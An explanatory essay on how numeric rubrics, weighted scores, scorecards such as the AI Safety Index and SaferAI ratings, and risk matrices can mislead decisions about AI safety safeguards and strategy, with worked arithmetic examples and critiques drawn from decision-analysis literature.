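# When Numeric Rubrics Mislead Decisions about AI Safety Architecture and Strategy

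## What a numeric rubric is and where AI safety decisions use one

A numeric rubric is a fixed list of criteria with a rule for scoring each one and a rule for combining the scores into a total or a verdict. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and public bodies use them to choose contractors. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, people use rubrics to decide which safeguards to build around a model (its safety architecture) and which research or policies to back (strategy). A safeguard may lower the chance of a catastrophe, annoy honest customers and take eight months to build. These effects have no common unit, so a rubric puts them on the same scale, for example by scoring each out of five.

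Numeric rubrics are older than their use in AI safety. They belong to multi-criteria decision analysis, the family of formal methods for comparing options on several criteria at once. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), published by the British government's Department for Communities and Local Government, gives some of the clearest practical guidance and describes applications as different as road schemes and possible sites for burying radioactive waste.

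### The parts and the formula

The options are the things being compared, and the criteria are the aspects on which assessors score them. A criterion is narrower than an objective. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024) gives the example of a crisis response service whose objective is to maximise the performance of its information system. The measurable criterion is the number of calls the system handles per hour. A score is the number one option receives on one criterion, and the performance matrix is the full grid of options against criteria.

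Scoring puts different kinds of things on one scale. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of a family choosing among seven toasters on six criteria. Price was in pounds, evenness of toasting was in stars from a consumer magazine, and a reheat setting was either present or absent. The family gave the cheapest toaster (£18) a score of 100 for price and the most expensive (£30) a score of 0, so a £25 model scored 42. A feature such as the reheat setting scored 100 if present and 0 if absent, and the family could then add the scores.

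Before adding, assessors usually multiply each score by a weight, a number that sets how much the criterion counts. The result is the weighted sum:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

V is the option's total and n is the number of criteria. The option's score on criterion 1 is s₁, the weight of criterion 1 is w₁, and so on up to criterion n. By convention, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which keeps V on the same scale as the scores. For example, if every score lies between 1 and 5, so does V. With equal weights, V is the ordinary average of the scores.

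Weights set the exchange rate between criteria. If one criterion has a weight of 0.4 and another 0.1, one point on the heavier criterion is worth four points on the lighter one, and anyone who accepts the formula accepts that trade. The total adds no information about the options beyond the scores and weights. The Government Analysis Function calls the method prescriptive because it gives the choice a decision-maker ought to make if they stick to the preferences they stated earlier.

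Some decisions select the option with the highest total, V. Others compare each option's V with a threshold, a fixed value that the option has to reach. A scoring error that is harmless in a ranking can be serious when there is a threshold. If an assessor sets every score half a point too high, the order of the options stays the same, but an inadequate option may reach the threshold.

### Who uses rubrics in AI safety

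AI developers use criteria and thresholds to decide how much protection a model needs. Several publish a frontier safety framework, a policy for assessing and managing severe risks from their most capable models. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table of such thresholds and the corresponding protections. One row covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another, on automated research, includes a numeric criterion, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

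OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High and Critical, and the company attaches specific commitments to each. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The company had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

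These frameworks fit the definition only loosely. Staff run tests that produce numbers, but most of the thresholds are written in words, so somebody has to judge whether the results meet them. The final decision isn't based on a weighted total.

Other users follow the formula more closely. Some outside groups grade AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, combines 37 indicators and the opinions of seven reviewers into one score per company, such as 2.66 for Anthropic. Funders score grant proposals to decide which safety research to fund. Governments score competing policies, although the UK allows the method in public spending decisions only for narrowing a long list of options. Researchers have also proposed scoring for organisations that buy AI. Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) simulated a medical institution choosing among ten diagnostic models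 on accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They ranked the models by the weighted sum and four other methods, using four sets of weights, and examined how much the rankings changed with the weights.

### Why people use them

The oldest argument for rubrics is consistency. People handle large amounts of complex information badly, which the Department for Communities and Local Government gives as the main reason for using formal methods. Someone comparing six proposals from memory will tend to dwell on cost for one and novelty for the next, but with a rubric they have to answer the same questions about all six.

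Rubrics also leave a record that other people can check, which makes a slip much easier to catch than it would be in prose. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a UK government guide from 2024, contains one in its worked example. Option C scores 40 on the first criterion in one table and 80 in the next, with no explanation. Because the guide shows its scores and weights, any reader can recalculate the totals. Under the first set of weights, Option C totals 78.5 with the 80 and 68.5 with the 40, and comes second to Option A either way. Under the second set, the discrepancy changes the result. Option C beats Option A by 83 to 82.5 with the 80, but would lose with a total of 75 if the 40 were used.

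Favouritism can also distort a rubric, since a team that has spent a year building a content filter has an interest in the filter winning. The Government Analysis Function recommends scoring in workshops, where a facilitator can ask how a view that looks biased relates to the organisation's aims. Under its guidance, subject experts report how well each option performs without letting their preferences influence the report, and the people responsible for the decision set the weights. In public tenders, buyers set the scoring scheme before the bids arrive, which makes it hard to tune the weights to favour a particular bid.

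All three arguments hold when the alternative to a rubric is a hunch. The Department for Communities and Local Government lists the advantages of its methods over "informal judgement unsupported by analysis". But a qualitative review, in which reviewers reach a judgement and defend it in writing from the evidence, also leaves a record and exposes the reviewers to challenge. The case for a rubric over that kind of review needs further support. Even with a formula, people still use personal judgement to choose the criteria, the weights and many of the scores, and someone who wants a particular result can adjust these choices to favour it.

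### A worked example: three safeguards against biological misuse

Suppose a developer has a model with enough biological knowledge to help a malicious user produce a pathogen. The developer is comparing three designs to prevent that misuse. The scores and weights below are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

The first design, filtering, uses a separate program that reads every request and answer and blocks those that look like help with a weapon. Under the second, verified access, the developer checks who a user is and what they work on before letting them use the model's advanced biology capabilities. The third removes dangerous material from the training data and retrains the model, so that it never learns that material. Filtering and verified access have real counterparts. Anthropic lists "classifier guards" (filters of this sort) and access controls for trusted users among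 its protections against chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety report on a model for the life sciences, has a section on "trust-based access".

The developer scores each design from 1 to 5 on four criteria, with 5 the best score on each. Risk reduction is how far the design cuts the chance of serious misuse when it works as intended. Resistance to circumvention is how well it holds up against people trying to get round it. Usefulness kept is how much of the model's value remains for legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. Speed of delivery is how soon the design can be in place.

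| Design | Risk reduction (weight 0.4) | Resistance to circumvention (0.4) | Usefulness kept (0.1) | Speed of delivery (0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on all traffic | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Verified access | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Removing training data | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.6 |

Verified access scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.7. Filters are quick to deliver and leave most of the model's usefulness intact, but those two criteria make up only a fifth of the weight, and the filters' low score for resistance to circumvention lowers their total by far more than those two criteria add. Removing the data is the hardest safeguard to circumvent and the slowest to deliver. Verified access has the highest score, by a tenth of a point. If the developer had instead asked which designs score at least 3.5, both verified access and data removal would have passed.

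The example assumes that the developer will pick only one design, though the table does not show this assumption. Anthropic, by contrast, lists filters and access controls side by side. The Government Analysis Function tells the people who commission and run an analysis to decide at the start whether they are choosing a single option or assembling a portfolio, because a portfolio needs a different analysis. The example uses a single choice to keep the arithmetic short.

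It is also deliberately crude. Nobody has written down the difference between a 3 and a 4, and the weights reflect only a feeling about what matters. The Government Analysis Function warns against sliding into "simple scoring", where scorers have lost track of what a criterion means, and notes that over-simplified analyses are common. The UK Treasury rejects simple scoring and weighting in the Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending.

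A total like 3.7 can mislead in three ways. The first is false precision, which means reporting or acting on a number as if it were known more exactly than the evidence allows. The developer would do this by relying on a lead of 0.1 when a one-point change in the risk reduction score moves a total by 0.4. The second is arbitrary weights, which have no defensible reason behind them. The Government Analysis Function finds that inexperienced practitioners often set weights from little more than the names of the criteria. The third is criteria that miss the real question, which make a total unsuitable for the decision even when the sum is correct. The family's top-scoring toaster had 70 points against 61 for the next, but it looked too long for their small kitchen and size was not among the six criteria, so they bought the runner-up.

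## Checking that the criteria ask the right question

It is better to check the criteria before anyone scores the options, because a missing criterion can waste months of work. The family choosing a toaster lost nothing by leaving size off their list, since they could still buy the runner-up. But a developer might find a similar gap only after spending eight months building the wrong safeguard.

### State the decision first

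The check starts with a written statement of the decision: who is choosing, what they want to achieve, which options they have, and what they could learn that would change their choice. "Assess our biological safeguards" specifies none of these. "Choose the safeguard that will do most over the next two years to stop this model helping anyone make a pathogen" is much better because it almost directly implies the criteria.

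A good way to find criteria is to ask what would change the choice. If the developer would abandon filters on learning that an amateur can get past them in an afternoon, then resistance to circumvention belongs on the list. The list should omit a design's elegance if nothing the developer could learn about it would change the choice.

In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney writes that people usually identify their options first and only then look for criteria to judge them by. He thinks this is backward, because options matter only as ways of getting what people value. His method, value-focused thinking, begins with everything the decision-maker cares about in the situation. Those values supply the criteria and can also suggest options nobody had considered. Keeney accepts that people will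 go back and forth between values and options, as long as the values come first.

The order matters because criteria drawn from the available options tend to describe the most obvious differences between them. Someone comparing a filter with an identity check will soon think of delays and annoyed customers, but may never think of a danger that neither design addresses. Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* uses "decision frame" to mean the range of appropriate options together with the fundamental objectives, which are the things the decision-maker wants for their own sake. Before any scoring begins, a frame limited to "measures we can add to our public service" has already ruled out retraining the model.

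Decision makers often seem to leave out relevant criteria. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite earlier research which found that firms often used too few criteria when comparing strategic options, and that organisations made better decisions when they considered a wider set. That is a reason to start with a long list, though a long list is more likely to include the same concern twice.

### Missing, duplicated and proxy criteria

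Assessors can look for a missing criterion by imagining two options with identical scores on everything. If they would still prefer one, the reason for that preference is missing from the list. They can also imagine that the winning option has failed badly a year later, write down the most likely causes, and check that each cause would have lowered at least one score.

Assessors can find duplicates by asking why each criterion matters. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, gives the example of a pipeline, where reducing accidents is a means of saving lives and avoiding environmental damage. A company that scores accidents as well as deaths and damage counts the same harm twice. If a criterion matters only because of another criterion on the list, one of the two should be removed.

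The three-design example avoids this problem only because the developer defined risk reduction as the effect of a safeguard when it works as intended. If the developer had defined it as the reduction in actual misuse, the score would already reflect people circumventing the safeguard, and the separate criterion for resistance to circumvention would count that weakness again.

Zach Stein-Perlman scores AI companies on safety on the website AI Lab Watch. After the site launched in 2024, a critic complained that it in effect gave credit in three different sections for work on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose output people can't easily check. A company with one team doing this work could gain points in all three sections.

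A proxy criterion stands in for something harder to measure. For instance, the number of people on a safety team may stand in for the quality of their work. Assessors can test a proxy by asking how someone could raise the score without improving what it stands for, and how hard that would be. If a filter is scored on how many requests it blocks, its designers can raise the score by blocking harmless ones. Few rubrics can do without proxies, but a high score is weaker evidence when the proxy is easy to manipulate.

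### The safeguards and a stolen model

The table comparing filters, verified access and data removal needs another criterion: whether each design still offers protection if someone steals the model. A trained model is a file of numbers, and someone who steals the file can run the model on their own computers. The filters are separate programs, and the identity checks used for verified access are part of the developer's service, so neither would restrict the thief. Removing dangerous material from the training data changes the model itself, so it is the only one of the three designs that could still offer protection after a theft, although a skilled thief might try to train the missing knowledge back in.

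Suppose the developer adds a fifth criterion, protection after theft, and gives filters 1, verified access 1 and data removal 4. Let the new criterion have weight w, and let the other weights shrink in proportion so that they all still add up to 1. The totals for the two leading designs become:

Verified access: 3.7(1 − w) + 1w

Data removal: 3.6(1 − w) + 4w

Data removal scores higher once w exceeds about 0.03. At w = 0.1, it leads 3.64 to 3.43. The developer could have spent weeks refining the four original scores and still chosen the wrong design, because the error was in the list of criteria.

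Whether theft belongs on the list depends on the decision. The original four criteria may be enough if the developer is only choosing how to police customers of its public service and a security team handles theft separately. They are not enough if the aim is to stop the model from helping anyone make a pathogen.

### SaferAI's scores for written commitments

Published report cards on AI companies raise the same difficulty, because many readers want to know which company is safest, but the criteria may measure something narrower. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored 12 frontier safety frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria, making 780 separate judgements. The criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying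 risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% to 100%. One criterion is whether the company defines the most risk it will accept in each area, even if only in words. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also combined the highest scores that any company had earned on each criterion, which gave a total of 51%. A company with the median score could therefore nearly triple it by copying commitments that its competitors had already made. The totals are low partly because the researchers used a standard they describe as aspirational, and Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it controls a third of its risks.

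Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed documents and did not examine conduct. A company with careful practices and a brief policy can therefore score below one that ignores its detailed policy. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and tests, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company can earn credit for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for promising an outside audit even if it chooses auditors who lack expertise or independence.

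The total is therefore a proxy for safety that a company can raise by rewriting a document. It is a better measure of how much the company has promised in writing that others could hold it to. Those promises can have legal consequences. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. This result needs particular care because, as the researchers disclose, SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The score could reflect favouritism, or it could be that people who know the criteria write documents that satisfy them. Readers can investigate because the researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

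### How the AI Safety Index reaches 2.66

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is broader, with 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that equals or surpasses people), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public sources. It also sent the companies a survey, which five completed.

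The seven outside reviewers then gave a letter grade to each whole domain that matched their expertise, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converts letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3. If three reviewers gave a company B, C+ and C in one domain, its domain score would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3, or 2.43. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

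Turning that average back into a letter adds false precision. Anthropic got a C+ because its 2.66 fell just short of the 2.7 required for a B-. If the Future of Life Institute rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, and the finding that no company did better than a C+ would no longer hold. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the institute's table and as a C+ in its text. In December 2025 the institute had given OpenAI 2.31 and a C+, so the lower letter in the table reflects a fall of 0.03.

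Rankings can also exaggerate small differences. In December, only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth. Meta then rose from sixth to fourth by gaining 0.22 points.

The gap between 2.66 and 2.28 is a little more than one step on the letter scale. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grades for risk assessment (C+) and existential safety (D+). Anthropic's lead comes from the other four domains, especially governance, where it has a B and OpenAI has a C. Converting the domain grades back into numbers suggests that governance and information sharing account for about three-fifths of the gap. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing.

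That is useful to someone deciding where to work or which company to trust with self-regulation, but it reveals little about whose model is less likely to give dangerous help. The trade publication eWeek similarly notes in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is more reliable than the overall grades, because Anthropic's grade is equal or higher in every domain. But the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers agreed.

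The Future of Life Institute lists several limits of its index. Companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Safety culture is hard to document, so the index may undervalue it. The harm benchmarks miss much of what happens to real users, including self-harm linked to chatbots. The institute also can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The index therefore largely leaves out theft, the criterion that is also missing from the safeguards table.

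### Where the two rankings differ

Five companies appear in both assessments. The last column gives the index's separate grade for safety frameworks.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Overall score, Future of Life Institute | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | C |
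| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | D |

The order is the same except for Meta and Google DeepMind. In SaferAI's assessment, Meta is one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, while in the index it is far behind. AI Lab Watch also scored Google DeepMind higher, at 20% to Meta's 5%.

Stelling and colleagues had already noticed this difference from other scorecards, including an earlier edition of the index, and attribute it to differences in what each assessment covers. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. The other scorecards also count work outside the framework, such as safety research.

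This explanation is reasonable for the overall scores, but it can't account for the last column. For that domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, and the reviewers still put Google DeepMind ahead. They were different people from SaferAI's assessors and were reading newer documents. Both companies had updated their frameworks in April 2026, after SaferAI's assessment closed, and Anthropic had also replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI scored.

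A decision shouldn't depend on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind in either list. The agreement about Anthropic and OpenAI is firmer, but the two assessments share indicators and some evidence, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

### Do the criteria penalise open models?

The French company Mistral came last in the index, with 0.33. It publishes the weights of its most capable models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. In a statement to Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the institute's approach penalises open efforts like its own. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls their circumstances require. It also said that letting a few companies decide privately what is safe for everyone is a risk, and that open models are a check on that power.

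One indicator counts against open models. It covers whether a company prevents people from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. The Future of Life Institute reasons that published weights may let malicious users remove safeguards this way. Another indicator favours open models because it treats weights that customers can run privately as good for user privacy.

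Publishing model weights does not explain most of Mistral's result. Z.ai also publishes the weights of its best model and scored 0.88, above xAI, which keeps its best model closed. Mistral had no safety framework of its own and did not return the survey. It scored 0.40 on a benchmark of whether models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies, where the next lowest score was 0.77. If reviewers had raised Mistral's grade for current harms from an F to a C-, the grade Z.ai received, its overall score would have risen to roughly 0.6, still a failing grade.

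The criticism about concentrated power is harder to dismiss. None of the 37 indicators measures it directly, and the institute lists it among the harms that its benchmarks do not capture. For a reader who considers it a major danger, the index lacks an important criterion. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but it helps explain which harms received the most attention.

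AI Lab Watch had faced the same complaint two years earlier. Critics said that its criteria for releasing models marked companies down for publishing weights, even though it was not clear that this was harmful at the time. Some of the measures it rewarded, such as checking users' identities, cannot be imposed consistently once anyone can download the model. One critic argued that a company with an excellent process for assessing risk should get full credit if that process favoured release.

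Stein-Perlman agreed that this part of the scorecard was flawed, but did not expect a correction to change any company's score. He suggested giving credit either for having a measure or for showing readiness to adopt it once models reached a stated level of danger. He acknowledged that companies could then earn points for saying they would do something later.

### A rubric without a total

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and advises against using them to produce a single overall grade. Its 21 indicators make the criteria more concrete. Credibility is how likely a framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. Robustness is how well the framework allows for surprises and for the failure of individual measures. The other criteria are feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the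 staff responsible, transparency and external scrutiny.

The three researchers list six limits:

- The criteria can show a company what to improve without showing it how.
- Abstract qualities such as robustness are hard to measure objectively, so graders may be inconsistent.
- Grading requires expertise that few people have.
- The list of criteria is probably incomplete.
- The six grades are hard to tell apart, especially in the middle.
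- All the criteria count equally, although they are unlikely to be equally important.

To illustrate the last limit, they imagine a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for the other five criteria. Such a framework would be feasible, transparent and open to scrutiny, but it would not keep anyone safe. Its grade-point average would be 5 × 4.0 ÷ 7, or about 2.9. That is a B-, which is higher than any company's overall grade in the 2026 index.

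They also propose that auditors apply the rubric with access to confidential information and key staff, which would help the auditors find out whether a company follows its own documents. Audits are slower than surveys of outside experts and work only if the company cooperates.

### What report cards are good for

Without report cards, someone comparing 12 companies would have to read more than 100 pages of policy in 12 different formats. Fixed criteria make the documents comparable, and reapplying them later can reveal a commitment that a company has quietly weakened. Once one company has adopted a measure, its competitors will find it harder to call it impractical. The gap between the median company and a combination of the best existing commitments is widest in governance, where the median company scored 20% and the combination would score 75%.

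Criticism can also be specific enough to act on. SaferAI's researchers attached suggestions for improvement to all 780 judgements. The Future of Life Institute tells OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and asks Google DeepMind to establish who can halt a release independently of its executives. A company can follow this advice even if it disagrees with its total score.

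There is less evidence that grades put pressure on companies to improve. Alaga and colleagues hope that companies competing for good grades will start a "race to the top". Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and noted that more than half of the companies now take part. Participation doesn't show that companies have become safer, and the same edition of the index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development. Grades may still have prevented something worse, but the index can't show that. Pressure can also go in the wrong direction, since companies may make impressive promises mainly for their reputation.

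When Stein-Perlman introduced a rebuilt version of AI Lab Watch in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. A reader asked why the site then showed so many scores, and he replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information. One of the site's designers suggested using the scores to choose what to read, starting where companies' scores differ most or are unusually high or low. Another reader thought the percentages were guesswork and asked what a score of 50% or 37% was supposed to mean.

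## Turning evidence into points on a scale

The meaning of a score such as 37% or 4 out of 5 depends on the kind of scale it belongs to. The usual classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. Members of a British committee had failed for seven years to agree on whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness, and Stevens thought they really disagreed about what counts as measurement.

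### Order, distance and proportion

On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only order. In Stevens's example of mineral hardness, a mineral rated 4 is harder than one rated 2, but the ratings don't show how much harder. An interval scale also shows distance, so the gap between 10°C and 20°C is the same as the gap between 20°C and 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is set by convention. A ratio scale has a true zero, so 20 months is twice as long as 10 months.

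Stevens distinguishes these scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. Lengths keep their meaning when they are all multiplied by the same number, as in converting inches to centimetres. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also involves adding a constant. Ordinal scores allow any change that preserves the order, so the codes 1, 2, 3 are no better than 1, 2, 4 or 10, 11, 500. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that depends on which of these codes the assessor chose. Conclusions based on the median avoid this problem, since the middle item stays in the middle under any change that preserves the order, but conclusions based on the average may not.

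Most rubric scores are ordinal. An assessor who gives three safeguards scores of 2, 4 and 5 has only ranked them. Adding such scores assumes that each one-point step is worth the same, though nobody has measured the steps. The Future of Life Institute makes this assumption when it converts letter grades into grade points, and so does anyone who averages rating-scale answers from a staff survey.

### Recoding the three designs

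In the safeguards example, verified access scored a tenth of a point higher than data removal. The developer could keep every judgement and weight but code the five levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so that each level is worth twice the one below.

| Design | Recoded scores (risk reduction, resistance, usefulness, speed) | Original total | Recoded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on all traffic | 8, 2, 8, 16 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
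| Verified access | 8, 8, 2, 4 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Removing training data | 4, 16, 4, 1 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

Data removal now wins easily, although nobody has changed their mind about any of the designs.

A little algebra shows how fragile the original result was. Call the value of the step from level 1 to level 2 *a*, the step from 3 to 4 *c*, and the step from 4 to 5 *d*. Verified access is one step ahead on risk reduction (4 against 3), which adds 0.4*c* to its lead, and one step behind on resistance to circumvention (4 against 5), which takes away 0.4*d*. The other two criteria add 0.1*a* between them, because the step from 2 to 3 cancels out. So:

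Lead of verified access = 0.4*c* − 0.4*d* + 0.1*a*

If each step on the scale is worth 1 point, data removal trails by 0.1. If the step from 4 to 5 is worth more than 1.25 times each of the others, data removal scores higher. The top step could easily be worth that much for resistance to circumvention, where it might separate a design that experts sometimes beat from one that no expert has beaten.

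Stevens wrote that averages of ordinal scores are wrong only to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal, and that they often give useful results. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who use his classification to decide which statistics are allowed ignore long-standing criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. A developer who accepts their objection still has a problem, because the 0.1 lead disappears under a coding just as reasonable as the original.

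### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, which may be a colour from green to red or the product of the two band numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists matrices as a common technique for combining qualitative values and describes risk modelling for the most capable AI as still at an early stage.

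Suppose a matrix gives likelihood a 1 below 1%, a 2 from 1% to 10%, and a 3 above that. Severity gets a 1 below 1,000 deaths, a 2 up to a million, and a 3 above that. An assessor uses it to compare a rare disaster with a likelier accident:

| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Matrix score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | 0.9% | 900,000 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 8,100 |
| Likelier accident | 11% | 900 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 99 |

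Expected deaths are the chance of an event multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. By that measure the disaster is about 82 times worse than the accident, yet the accident scores higher. The ranking is even further off for anyone who thinks very large catastrophes deserve extra weight.

The error arises because every number within a band gets the same score. A chance of 0.9% gets the same score as one in a billion, and 900,000 deaths get the same score as 1,000. If the assessor raised the chance of the disaster from 0.9% to 1%, its score would double to 4. That score covers everything from 10 expected deaths (1% of 1,000) to 100,000 (10% of a million).

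*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It also showed that matrices can do worse than chance when worse events tend to be rarer. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) points out that this pattern is normal, because people have worked hard to make the worst events rare.

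Cox's demonstration needs only a two-by-two matrix. In it, frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5, and the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both, so the matrix rates it low. Its risk, the product of the two, is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 is high on one, so it rates medium, but its risk is only 0.035. Every hazard rated medium here has a lower risk than every hazard rated low, so the matrix ranks them worse than a coin toss would.

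Cox then set out three conditions for a minimally consistent risk matrix, which Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Every red risk should be larger than every green one, a slight increase in likelihood and severity should not turn green straight into red, and equal risks should share a colour as far as the grid allows. Only one three-colour pattern for a three-by-three matrix meets these conditions. Cells with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity are green, the cell with the highest of both is red, and the other three are yellow. Even this pattern can't match the true ranking of risks perfectly, because lines of equal risk are curved and cells have straight edges.

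With those colours, the rare disaster and the more likely accident would both be green. The matrix would avoid ranking them in the wrong order only by giving them the same rating. A 0.9% chance of a hundred million deaths would also be green.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, examined 30 papers from the oil and gas industry that recommended risk matrices and showed one in use. In 25 of them higher numbers meant worse risks, and in the other five lower numbers did. The choice of direction can reverse a ranking. In the three-by-three matrix above, a risk in the middle band on both scales scores 4 and outranks a very likely but minor risk, which scores 3. If the assessor numbers the bands in the opposite direction, both scores stay the same, but lower now means worse, so the minor risk ranks first.

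Thomas and his co-authors also found that small changes to the edges of the bands could reorder the risks. An open-ended top band also hides differences between large losses. In one scheme, every loss above $20 million gets the highest score, including a $50 billion loss on the scale of BP's from the Macondo blowout. Thomas and his co-authors looked for published scientific studies showing that matrices improve decisions and found none.

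### Why people defend matrices

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept the mathematical criticisms. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that matrices can mislead, especially when users are inexperienced or biased. He values them because they prompt discussion and keep workshops on track, and he argues that any tool will misrank some risks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them as a quick way to direct attention to the most significant issues and explain those issues to non-specialists.

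Some evidence suggests that the worst errors are less common in practice than in theory. Vatanpour and her co-authors used Canadian data to build a matrix for 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox had warned about. Even so, every risk the matrix rated medium was larger than every risk it rated low, although the low category covered a thousandfold range. The researchers produced a reversal only by generating extra data points that fitted the pattern. They advise using a matrix to inform a decision, but not to drive it. Their result is only mildly reassuring, because they set the severity values themselves, as powers of ten that followed the matrix's categories.

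Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested the claim about communication more directly in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*. In two online experiments with 2,699 people, they found that a matrix was not always better than a short paragraph of text. *The Risk Matrix*, a Winton Centre leaflet on the same research, reports that people got 7 of 18 comparisons right with one design and 11 with another.

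*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* challenges the argument that matrices are worth using because they are quick. Even in an emergency, it recommends a very simple numerical estimate or an informal review by experienced managers instead of a matrix. A matrix can still be a reasonable agenda for a meeting, but its defenders' arguments give little reason to set spending priorities by its scores, or to approve a model because none of its risks were in the red cells.

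### Two AI frameworks under the same tests

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the chipmaker NVIDIA scores hazards from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

NVIDIA scores a hazard's frequency from 1 to 4 and each of the other four parts 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for worse hazards. A highly probable hazard with the middle level on everything else scores 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 16. A very improbable hazard with the worst level on everything else also scores 16, from 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2). If NVIDIA had coded the three levels as 1, 2 and 3, the probable hazard would score 64 and the improbable one 36.

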